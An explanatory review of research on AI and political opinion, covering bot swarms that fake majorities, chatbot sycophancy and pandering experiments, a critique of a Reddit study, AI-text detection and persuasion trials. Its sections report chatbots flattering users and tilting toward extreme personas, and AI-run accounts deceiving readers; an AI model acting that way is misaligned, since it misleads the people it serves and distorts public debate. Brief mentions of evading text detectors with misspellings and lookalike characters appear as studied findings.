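If 30 people in an online discussion oppose a proposal and ten support it, an operator can make supporters appear to lead by 35 to 30 by adding 25 AI-run accounts in favour. No real person has changed their mind, but anyone who joins the discussion later sees a majority for the proposal.

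The deception works because people treat separate voices as separate evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is equally likely to be true or false, and believes that each commenter is right about such rumours 60 per cent of the time. If five commenters independently say it is true, the reader should be about 88 per cent confident. If one person controls all five accounts, the reader has heard only one opinion and should be at most 60 per cent confident.

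Older networks of automated accounts tried the same trick, but they were easier to catch because they often posted identical text on a fixed schedule. In the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear, accounts would have lasting identities and memories, coordinate with one another, vary their wording and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* compares a swarm to "a coordinated social organism". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) warns against calling every campaign that uses AI a swarm, since a person may still direct all the fake accounts, though the distinction makes little difference to someone reading the faked discussion above.

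A fake majority can support any position, including a moderate one. It would push politics towards the extremes if operators used it to make fringe opinions look normal, or if they gave hostile communities separate stories to keep them apart. Schroeder and colleagues also describe swarms that harass politicians, journalists and academics until they withdraw from public life. If the people who withdrew were mostly moderates, the remaining debate would be more extreme without anyone changing their mind.

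Experiments support parts of the argument. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used ChatGPT to rewrite, in many ways, messages that two American disinformation campaigns had repeated word for word. The rewritten messages made people more likely to think that others agreed, according to the title of a talk on the experiment, *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information*. The technique is already in use. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India that shares its main title with the DC Weekly paper, found that people there described AI-varied versions of repeated messages. It also notes that AI was used less to fake events in the 2024 elections than researchers had expected.

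AI agents can also change what a group settles on without arguing for anything. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), agents joined human groups as ordinary members and, through small mutual adjustments, shifted the shared expressions the groups adopted. Groups that converged strongly settled on more abstract and less informative expressions, so the drift in this case was towards blandness rather than extremes. People may also give up a way of describing something much more readily than a political conviction.

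The blog post *ai swarms and the myth of the online public square*, by pixelraider, objects that the warning assumes online discussion once reflected what people really believed. That is a fair correction to any claim that AI is about to spoil a healthy public debate. But it doesn't defeat the argument, because a distorted picture of public opinion can become more distorted, and it can mislead people even if it was never accurate.

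Reach is a more serious difficulty. Schroeder and colleagues note that one per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of what Russia's Internet Research Agency posted in its 2016 operation, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think the operation illustrates the limits of human-run campaigns in cost and speed, though they don't claim that it failed entirely for technical reasons, since it also aimed to sow uncertainty and distrust. AI could remove those limits, but undecided people would still have to see the faked majority.

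Schroeder and colleagues also note that some users are moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. Those users would be harder to fool. But people who learn to distrust crowds of strangers online may also dismiss a real majority, so some propagandists might welcome being exposed.

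## Do chatbots pull people towards the centre or further to their own side?

Unlike propagandists, most people who ask a chatbot about immigration or taxes don't tell it what to argue, so they get its default answer. Chatbots might draw some extremists back towards the centre if that answer is usually moderate, or leave people surer of what they already believed if it usually agrees with them. There is evidence for both tendencies, and both can appear in the same conversation.

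### The Financial Times test

For *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), Financial Times data journalist Burn-Murdoch tested how the most widely used chatbots shape political conversations. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with language models simulating users. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, half of the simulated users had no stated political background and half had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch then used YouGov polling to match users to the chatbots that people with their politics prefer.

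All the chatbots drew conversations away from the extremes. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, pulled towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre, on average, when the chatbots had information about their politics.

A pull towards the centre-right moderates only people who start further right. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), Grok's answers sit at 60 and another chatbot's at 40. A Grok user at 90 would move towards the centre, but one at 55 would move away from it, as would a user of the other chatbot at 45. The two chatbots could make hardliners more moderate and still push moderates on either side of the centre slightly apart.

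### Why the answers might be moderate

Burn-Murdoch's explanation begins with how few companies supply chatbots. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes his comparison of chatbots with radio and television, which elites and experts dominated because entry was so hard, whereas the printing press and TikTok let radical voices in. The companies that build leading chatbots also train them on much the same text. Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that this is why rival models give similar answers, and that those answers often keep to a shared view of reality even when audiences don't want to hear it.

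The philosopher Dan Williams calls language models a "technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards experts. In a passage quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), he argues that companies hoping to profit from expert-level answers have a reason to avoid partisan or false ones, which could also damage their reputations or get them sued.

Some of these reasons are likely to last longer than others. Having few suppliers makes answers similar but doesn't make them moderate, and a single owner who wanted a partisan chatbot could reach a very large audience. Roper objects that the owners have even less interest in challenging the powerful than most media companies do. The commercial argument depends on customers paying for accuracy, and Brady and Finkel reply that a company that funds its chatbot through advertising has more to gain from flattery. The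 shared training text will probably last longest as a cause, though further training can change how a model uses it.

### What the test assumed

A week after the article appeared, the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch criticised its method in UnHerd (2026). He says Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average, 80 per cent the user's starting position and 20 per cent the chatbot's response. The table applies that formula to two users who start 80 points apart, at 10 and 90.

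| Chatbot's answers to the two users | Users' positions afterwards | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to both | 18 and 82 | 64 |
| 30 to one, 70 to the other | 14 and 86 | 72 |
| 10 to one, 90 to the other | 10 and 90 | 80 |
| 0 to one, 100 to the other | 8 and 92 | 84 |

In the second row, the chatbot shifts its answers a long way towards each user's views, but the formula still records moderation. It records polarisation only if the chatbot is more extreme than the user. The test therefore measured where chatbots' answers lie and relied on the assumption that people would move towards them.

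Burn-Murdoch supported the 20 per cent figure with an experiment published in *Science*. Rosen-Birch points out that the experiment tested chatbots instructed to persuade, and gives no grounds for expecting every user to move 20 per cent of the way towards an ordinary chatbot's view. A real user may skim a balanced answer, remember the half they liked and keep the same view. Rosen-Birch also doubts that one language model talking to another can represent a person, since models tend towards agreement and consensus.

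Rosen-Birch goes too far when he complains that the article ignored sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person or text it is answering, because Burn-Murdoch reported that his results held after allowing for it. Rosen-Birch has a stronger case when he questions the premise that social media drives people to extremes. That premise rests on an earlier Burn-Murdoch column, which showed that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. Radicals may post more, in which case the figures provide little evidence about whether the platforms changed their views.

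Simulated users also debate policy much of the time, which real users seldom do. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million real conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9 per cent. Most of the political requests were practical, such as asking for information, a draft or help with an official document. Helping someone with a benefits form gives a chatbot little opportunity to moderate their views. But after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, American users' political messages became more opinionated, emotional and ideologically extreme, with no comparable change among users elsewhere. The collections aren't a random sample of users, so the 3.9 per cent may not hold for everyone.

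### What happened to real people

Experiments with people can measure the shift in opinion that Burn-Murdoch had to assume. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals on voting rules, energy, taxes, benefits and chatbots, for ten minutes on average. The rest, the comparison group, discussed travel. Nobody told the models to persuade.

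About 44 per cent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. But the spread of opinion didn't shrink. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, which was not reliably different from the change in the comparison group. The average distance between Democrats and Republicans rose by 0.03, which could easily be chance.

Hewitt and colleagues compared these results with deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study a subject, question experts and discuss it in small groups. Those polls had narrowed the distance between the parties by 0.31 on the same proposals. The chatbots did not bring the parties closer together, but they tended to move average opinion on each proposal in the same direction as the polls had, so they may well have passed on some of what citizens learn from deliberation. The six models had very similar effects,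 so the difference between Grok and its rivals in the Financial Times test may affect real people less than it affected simulated users.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that an ordinary chatbot led people who leaned in opposite directions to make more similar decisions. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. Without the chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

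Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. The reduction in disagreement happens to match Burn-Murdoch's 20 per cent, but it came mainly from economic choices, about which participants had probably formed a view only minutes earlier. Few of the tasks resembled a political argument. One asked about a hypothetical policy that would raise incomes by $5,000 and cause 10 per cent inflation, a choice with no obvious link to party loyalty. The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues is the better guide to politics, and it gives no sign that ordinary chatbots bring the two sides closer together.

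### Chatbots that take the user's side

Fears about chatbot sycophancy are well founded. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. Wang and colleagues found that AI-assisted comments on Reddit also shift towards the political stance of what they reply to.

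*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of sycophantic chatbots' political effects, in three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot was instructed to validate some participants' opinions and to question others', and it had no special instructions for a third group. The comparison group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

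*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the comparison group. These shifts after one conversation are small, and an ordinary persuasion study could miss them because supporters and opponents of gun control move in opposite directions and the average stays the same. The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

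The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested whether flattery or information made opinions more extreme. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeable one ended up more extreme than those who talked to the disagreeable one, but there was no difference when the chatbots only validated or challenged people without giving facts. The change in opinions came from a one-sided choice of facts, although flattery did make the conversation more enjoyable.

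Conlon and Schwardmann's data support the same conclusion. Their ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. But someone who hears six arguments for their own view and four against may not have thought of those four before. When the researchers told the chatbot to make users feel confident in their leaning, the supportive share rose to 77 per cent and the moderating effect almost disappeared. The balance of arguments predicted the effect better than the amount of flattery did.

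The experiments suggest that an ordinary chatbot isn't agreeable enough to make people more extreme on average, but that a more agreeable one would do so on divisive political issues. The effect on reasoning may be more harmful. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) as evidence that AI can strengthen people's habit of looking for confirmation when they try to solve a classic logic puzzle.

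Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, and regarded the agreeable ones as unbiased and the others as highly biased. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed an extra-agreeable chatbot less than the ordinary one, and thought it less useful. Both findings can be true if people like some validation but tire of too much. Ordinary chatbots may already be near the level of agreeableness people prefer. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, they found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

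A chatbot that disagrees politely might also escape some of the hostility. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), an experiment whose title gives its main result, had chatbots agree or disagree with participants' views. Participants recognised agreement more reliably than disagreement, perhaps because the chatbots were so respectful.

### The users who matter most

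An average effect near zero could hide a large one among people who are already extreme. *AI Pandering* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this group. In the study, simulated users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, revealing their politics only indirectly. The chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of the conversations. They recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The tendency was strongest with extreme and confrontational personas.

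This result and the Financial Times test could both be right, although they appear to contradict each other. As the second row of the table above shows, a chatbot can shift its answer a long way towards an extremist's view and still be milder than the extremist. Simulated users can't show whether a real person would come away calmer or encouraged, because that depends on what the person takes from the answer. The effect of chatbots on people who already hold extremist beliefs needs separate evidence.

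Automated tests can also give a misleading picture of how chatbots behave. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of chatbot behaviour, compared GPT-4o in its ordinary chat window with the same model reached through the API, the interface programmers use. Bad behaviour was nearly twice as intense on average through the API. In the chat window, the newer GPT-5 pushed back more and was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so findings about one model may not apply to its successor.

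Simulated partisans may also react more strongly than real ones. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small, freely downloadable models to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to endorse tweets from the start of the war in Ukraine. Half the tweets used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. The models answered in the role of a typical social media user, a left-leaning one or a right-leaning one.

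| Average endorsement | Left-leaning | Typical | Right-leaning | Left–right gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tweets | 3.36 | 2.92 | 3.43 | 0.08 |
| Tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or fear | 2.41 | 2.10 | 3.43 | 1.02 |

Without a political identity, the models rated the heated tweets poorly. When they were assigned one, the left and right ratings differed by a full point on those tweets and by almost nothing on the plain ones. For extracts from news articles, the gap rose from about 0.24 on plain text to 0.52 on heated text. Some of the difference may reflect which side's slogans happened to be in the collection.

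Antelmi and colleagues stress that the scores don't measure a change of belief in models or people. The experiment casts doubt on any study that uses partisan personas in place of voters, including both of the tests that seem to disagree about chatbots. An operator who gives fake accounts a political identity may also find that they favour inflammatory posts without being told to.

### One moderate answer for everyone

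If the optimists are right and chatbots gradually bring their users closer to a single, well-informed, moderate answer, people with opposing politics would at least argue from the same facts. Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* recounts Williams's comparison of chatbots to the expert bureaus that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts for a public too busy to find them. Williams thinks chatbots can do this better than human experts, because they answer each person's own question, stay patient with sceptics and don't talk down to them. Chatbots' influence matches the results of deliberative polls, which is some evidence that their answers push people in a sensible direction.

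Williams also concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might reduce the diversity of ideas in society. A moderate view can also be false, since what counts as moderate depends on what other people currently think. In the United States of the 1850s, for example, leaving slavery alone in the states that already had it was a moderate position.

A more serious problem is that commentators who rely on the same source make the same mistakes. Imagine 100 commentators who each get one question in ten wrong. If they work independently, about ten of them are wrong on any given question, and the other 90 can correct them. If they all rely on one model with the same error rate, the total number of mistakes is the same, but all 100 are wrong on the same questions and nobody notices. Switching to a rival model helps less if it was trained on the same text. Readers may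 also check claims less often. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that people are less likely to click through to websites when search results include an AI summary.

There is good evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike, but so far there is less evidence that it makes their beliefs more alike. In an experiment at MIT, people who used a language model to write essays tended to converge on common words and ideas, and some felt that the essays weren't theirs at all. People can hand in similar essays without coming to share the opinions in them, and in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, opinions were at least as spread out after the conversations as before.

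If opinions did converge, shared mistakes could help extremists more than their rarity suggests. Someone who noticed every chatbot and mainstream commentator making the same error would find the right answer only on the fringe, and might then trust the fringe on other things.

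## Did online political discussion change once people could post AI-written comments?

If AI-written comments changed the mix of opinions online, posts from before and after ChatGPT's sudden release on 30 November 2022 should differ. Wang and colleagues looked for that difference on Reddit and concluded that political comments became both more partisan and more polite, but their evidence for greater partisanship has a serious flaw.

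### Three months either side of ChatGPT

The study covers r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, which has about 8.8 million members. Wang and colleagues collected 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors. Some were posted from September 2022 through February 2023, the three months before and after ChatGPT's release. The rest come from the same six months a year earlier, for comparison.

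This is a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one period with the change in another. If comments became two points more partisan between autumn and winter in the year ChatGPT was released, and one point more partisan between the same seasons a year earlier, the estimated effect of ChatGPT is one point. This assumes that the change would have been the same in both years without ChatGPT.

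The researchers measured political slant using phrases that one party used more often than the other in Congress in 2021. Democrats favoured phrases such as "gun violence", and Republicans favoured phrases such as "illegal immigrants" and "gas prices". Each comment received a score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) based on the phrases it contained, and at least half of the comments scored exactly zero. The researchers then used authors' average scores from June to November 2021 to classify them as liberal-leaning (below zero), conservative-leaning (above zero) or neutral (exactly zero). Neutral authors made up 59.4 per cent of the total but wrote only 17.9 per cent of the comments.

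The score measures word choice rather than opinion, so a socialist who complains about gas prices can be scored as a Republican. On this measure, conservative-leaning commenters wrote 3.5 million comments and liberal-leaning ones 2.2 million, which is surprising for a forum with a left-wing reputation. Wang and colleagues checked the score against seven machine-learning classifiers. All seven agreed with it in direction, but even the best match explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation. Averaging over millions of comments can make such a noisy measure usable, as long as the noise is unrelated to how the researchers sorted the commenters.

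### More partisan, according to the estimates

Relative to the comparison year, liberal-leaning authors' comments became 0.0030 more liberal after ChatGPT's release, and conservative-leaning authors' comments became 0.0026 more conservative. Neutral authors' comments moved by 0.0003. The partisan shifts are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues say that a shift of this size would move a median comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its own side, but this makes the change sound bigger than it is, because so many comments are tied at zero that a tiny shift moves a comment past all the others.

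The estimates were about four times larger for rare posters (the least active 90 per cent of commenters) than for frequent ones. Rare posters' comments also seemed to become about three words longer and more predictable to a language model, which the researchers took as signs that these people were using AI.

The proposed explanation is that AI-assisted replies shift towards the views they answer. Wang and colleagues used a detector to pick out comments that AI had probably helped to write, and compared each reply with its author's average slant before ChatGPT. The suspected AI replies moved further towards the position of the comment they answered. This made people more partisan when they replied to an ally and more moderate when they replied to an opponent, and the first effect was stronger. If this is right, a model can polarise a forum without an extreme slant of its own, by amplifying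 the slant of each thread. The experiments on sycophantic chatbots make the idea plausible.

Wang and colleagues are careful to say that they measured what people posted, and that the authors' beliefs may not have changed at all.

### Which winter moved?

The estimated effect is one change minus another, and the table shows both. A minus sign means a move in the liberal direction.

| Authors | Change in the comparison winter (2021–22) | Change in the ChatGPT winter (2022–23) | Estimated effect of ChatGPT |
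|---|---|---|---|
| All liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Frequent posters | +0.0021 | −0.0001 | −0.0022 |
| Rare posters | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Most liberal third | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | −0.0146 |
| All conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Frequent posters | −0.0022 | −0.0003 | +0.0019 |
| Rare posters | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |
| Most conservative third | −0.0115 | −0.0003 | +0.0112 |

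Online political discussion hardly changed in the winter when ChatGPT arrived. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the winter before, when both sides moved towards the centre.

The way the researchers sorted the authors could have produced that drift through regression to the mean. They sorted them using comments from June to November 2021, which includes the comparison year's entire "before" period, September to November 2021.

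Suppose two Reddit users have identical moderate views. In October 2021, one comments on a shooting, mentions gun violence and goes into the liberal group. The other complains about gas prices and goes into the conservative group. By January both are discussing something else, and their scores have fallen back towards zero, where they stay through the autumn of 2022 and the following winter. A difference-in-differences calculation uses the fall in the first winter as the baseline for the second, so the absence of a second fall counts as evidence that ChatGPT made both users more partisan.

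Regression to the mean should also affect some authors more than others. Luck has more influence on an average of three comments than on an average of three hundred, so rare posters' scores should move further back toward the mean than frequent posters' scores. The most extreme scores should move furthest. The table shows both patterns.

The timing also fits regression to the mean, so it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT was responsible than it looks. Wang and colleagues report that the two sides moved apart immediately after ChatGPT's launch, with almost no trend beforehand. But the sorting period ended on 1 December 2021, almost exactly a year before the launch, so regression to the mean would have started at the same point in the calendar. An immediate jump is also odd for a product that people were only gradually learning to use.

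### Could the drift be seasonal?

Wang and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, treating the drift of 2021–22 as a normal winter pattern. They cite research suggesting that political and moral views vary with the seasons. On that reading, the drift would have happened again in 2022–23 without ChatGPT, so its absence is an effect of ChatGPT. They acknowledge that they found a departure from the previous year's pattern rather than an absolute move apart.

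If the drift is seasonal, it should appear in other winters. The study's appendix includes a test that moves the supposed launch date back a year, so that the test period includes the winter of 2020–21. Liberal-leaning authors moved by 0.0003 that winter and conservative-leaning authors by 0.0001, both in the liberal direction, so there was no general drift to the centre. However, the disputed presidential election and the storming of the Capitol that winter might have hidden a seasonal pattern.

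A second test moves the launch date to 30 May 2022, six months before anyone could use ChatGPT. It should show no effect, but it shows one of 0.0036 for liberals and 0.0020 for conservatives, this time towards the centre. An effect as large as the one at the real launch date suggests that something is wrong with the method, although Wang and colleagues take the reversed direction as proof that no polarising trend was already under way. The comparison in this test runs from the spring to the summer of 2021, so users enter the sorting period halfway through and suddenly look more partisan. In 2022, neither side moved by more than 0.0003.

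The last test uses the midterm elections of 8 November 2022. In the comparison year, the weeks before and after that date both fall inside the sorting period, so regression to the mean should have little effect. The estimates in that year are indeed small, at 0.0009 for liberals and 0.0004 for conservatives.

Regression to the mean therefore explains the main result and all three test results, while the seasonal explanation does not easily account for at least two of the tests. The researchers could settle which explanation is right by sorting commenters according to what they wrote before either year of the study and rerunning the analysis. Until someone does, the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT made Reddit more partisan. There could still be a smaller effect that the study's measure was too crude to detect.

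Low early use of ChatGPT is another reason to doubt the estimate. Suppose people used AI for 5 per cent of comments in ChatGPT's first three months. For the overall average to shift by 0.003, those comments would have to be 0.06, or nearly two standard deviations, more partisan on average than what people would otherwise have written. Wang and colleagues also note that early adopters may be unusually prone to polarisation.

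The signs that rare posters were using AI have the same problem as the slant estimates. The average length of their comments changed by less than 0.2 words in the ChatGPT winter. The three-word "increase" comes from their comments getting shorter in the comparison year. The sorting may have caused this too, since a rare poster counted as partisan only after using one of the listed phrases, and a long comment is more likely to contain one.

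### A slightly calmer forum

The evidence on hostility is better. Hostility fell on both sides in the ChatGPT winter by about 0.004, a small change of around 3 per cent of a standard deviation. It barely changed in the comparison winter, so the sorting of authors can't explain the fall. The measure is based on how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", and matches experts' judgements of hostility 74 per cent of the time. Toxicity, a prediction of how many people would find a comment toxic, fell by about 0.002, which could more easily be due to chance.

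Whether AI caused the drop in hostility is less clear. In the winter when ChatGPT was released, hostility fell about as much among frequent posters, who showed little sign of using AI, as among occasional posters. Occasional posters' comments had also become less hostile the previous winter, before ChatGPT was available. Hostility fell even in comments that the detector classed as human-written. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms and that people followed. For that to be true, a small number of AI comments would have had to change how people wrote across a huge forum within weeks.

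The midterm elections offer a simpler explanation for the fall in hostility. They took place in 2022, during the "before" period, and 2021 had no national election, so people may just have become less hostile after the campaign. Wang and colleagues tested whether the midterms explained the change in slant, but not whether they explained the fall in hostility.

### Telling AI text from human text

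Reddit doesn't record which comments a machine wrote, so the researchers had to infer this. They relied partly on a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to catch text from GPT-2, a much weaker model than ChatGPT. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), a survey of the field, puts its accuracy at about 95 per cent on web pages generated by GPT-2. Detectors can do much worse outside the conditions they were built for. *Towards a Robust Detection of Language Model Generated Text* (2023) describes an experiment in which misspellings cut the share of machine text the OpenAI detector caught from 97 per cent to about 23 per cent, and swapping letters for lookalike characters cut it to 0.26 per cent.

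On Reddit, the detector made the opposite mistake, giving the median comment only a 16.5 per cent chance of being human, although three of the study's four three-month periods came before ChatGPT. The researchers therefore treated the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of comments as AI-assisted. That rule would label 30 per cent of comments even if nobody had used AI. It would probably also miss the paper's own example, a comment whose author openly said that ChatGPT had written it, because the detector gave that comment a 13 per cent chance of being human, close to the median.

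Wang and colleagues reply that mistakes about individual comments average out over millions of comments. This is true of random mistakes, but not if the detector regularly confuses long, formal comments with AI text. The supposed AI comments were longer than the others, and a longer reply has more room to repeat the vocabulary of its thread, which alone might produce the echoing. To test this, researchers could check whether comments with equally low scores echoed their threads just as much before ChatGPT existed.

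Newer detectors seem less prone to false alarms. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites a finding by Lee, of Epoch AI, that detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors. But even rare false alarms can inflate estimates when AI text is scarce. Suppose AI wrote 1 per cent of a million posts, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human ones. It will flag 9,000 AI-written posts and 9,900 human ones, nearly double the true number of AI-written posts.

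Human readers can't reliably identify AI-written political posts. SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people tried to tell real posts about the 2024 American presidential debate from AI-generated ones. They identified the AI posts in 58.6 per cent of comparisons, only slightly better than guessing. They also tended to assume that negative posts came from people and positive ones from AI, which would make negative AI posts harder to spot.

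### How much political content is AI-made?

The most useful estimate for text comes from X during the 2024 American election. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* put the AI-generated share at about 1.4 per cent of texts and 12 per cent of images. Roughly 3 per cent of the accounts that spread AI text were responsible for 80 per cent of it.

These figures probably miss some skilful fakes. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), from the same project, reports that the researchers trained their text detector partly on tweets that GPT, Claude and Gemini wrote at their request in the style of Twitter users. An operator who gives each account a detailed personality may produce text that looks quite different. But even if the true share was several times higher, people still wrote the great majority of posts.

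In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) looked for groups of suspicious messages, because a single message from an artificial campaign may look human. The method scores each message with a detector, then adds up the scores by user, topic and time. It picked out clear patterns when Grimme planted GPT-written campaigns in real data. In posts about the 2024 election, it detected increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

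That supports the claim that AI content was growing during the campaign. But the real posts had no labels, so nobody can check the results as Grimme could with the planted ones. Many people also post about the same subject at once during a televised debate, which can look like coordination. A rising count of AI messages doesn't show whether they were more extreme than the rest or whether anyone read them.

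Investigators sometimes find a network and count its output directly. *Digital Yard Signs*, a report from Clemson University, describes one that used at least 686 AI-run accounts and more than 130,000 posts to try to influence the same election. The operators began with ChatGPT and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024). Engagement was fairly low. Darren Linvill, one of the report's authors, told Axios that bots were still a small percentage of the accounts posting about politics. Such counts are reliable for the network they cover, but they leave out undetected networks.

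Much higher numbers often measure something other than AI-written comments. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports a company's estimate that as many as one in four replies on X about Georgia's race for governor came from "inauthentic" accounts at certain times, including debate week. But people may write the replies on such accounts themselves or post AI text from genuine ones.

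Parties also use AI openly. DRI, a democracy research group, found that about 7 per cent of posts by the far-right AfD's accounts during the 2025 German election contained AI-generated content, the highest share of any party. This partly supports the idea that those at the political extremes adopt the technology first, but the finding covers only Facebook and Instagram, and the AfD might have posted just as much without AI.

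The figures from 2024 and 2025 may already be out of date. Moore (2026) reports a study that found nearly half of all long posts on LinkedIn are AI-generated. LinkedIn users have good reason to want polished prose, so AI writing may be far less common in political arguments, but 1.4 per cent is probably too low for X today.

### Counting harmful fakes

Fact-checkers start from content that has already caused concern. The British charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026. According to Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, people saw these items tens of millions of times. The researchers judged 94 of them to be substantially false or misleading, and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate.

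They then used a risk model, which rated 46 items, or 41 per cent, as having substantial potential to cause or contribute to harm, including social unrest, vigilante violence, abuse, fraud and belief in dangerous conspiracy theories. The other 66 had little or no such potential. These ratings are of potential harm, so they don't show that the 46 items caused harm, let alone radicalised anyone.

Full Fact also says that the sample isn't exhaustive, so its 41 per cent can't be applied to AI content in general. The sample consists of videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots, so it is a poor guide to written comments. Even a large increase in sincere but extreme opinion wouldn't appear in it, because fact-checkers look for false claims.

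Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) says that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, but that share also depends on which claims its staff choose to investigate. According to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), the charity has warned that people mislead others more often by misusing genuine information than by making things up.

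## How far does an AI-written message or conversation move political opinion?

Randomised experiments can show whether a machine-written post changed anyone's mind, which detectors and fact-checkers can't. Researchers have now run these experiments on tens of thousands of people. The effects range from about two points on a 100-point scale for a short text to more than 20 percentage points for a conversation, partly because studies measure opinion differently.

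### A text people read once

The weakest treatment is a fixed message that people read once. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message and rated the policy again. The comparison group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. The others read an argument for the policy that was written by AI, written by a member of the public, or chosen by an earlier participant from five written by AI.

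| Policy | AI message | AI message picked from five | Lay person's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.62 | 5.04 | 3.36 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave or automatic voter registration | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

The differences between the AI and lay messages could easily be due to chance. So even the models of 2022 could match amateur writers, although that is a low standard. In the gun control experiment, about 94 per cent of those who read the AI's text thought a person had written it.

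In the smoking and gun control experiments, the AI messages worked better on people who already favoured the policy. Somebody who started at 80 moved about three points further than somebody who started at 20. Strong Democrats moved about five points further than strong Republicans, which implies that strong Republicans hardly moved. Messages like these would push the parties slightly further apart. Bai and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. The lay people's messages also worked better on Democrats, so the partisan difference isn't specific to AI.

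*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) predicts that further increases in model size will make static messages only slightly more persuasive. It attributes larger models' advantage over smaller ones to writing coherently and staying on topic.

A conversation doesn't necessarily have a bigger effect than a single message, even though it lets a chatbot answer a person's own objections. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried tailored and interactive messages on controversial American issues and found that neither was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

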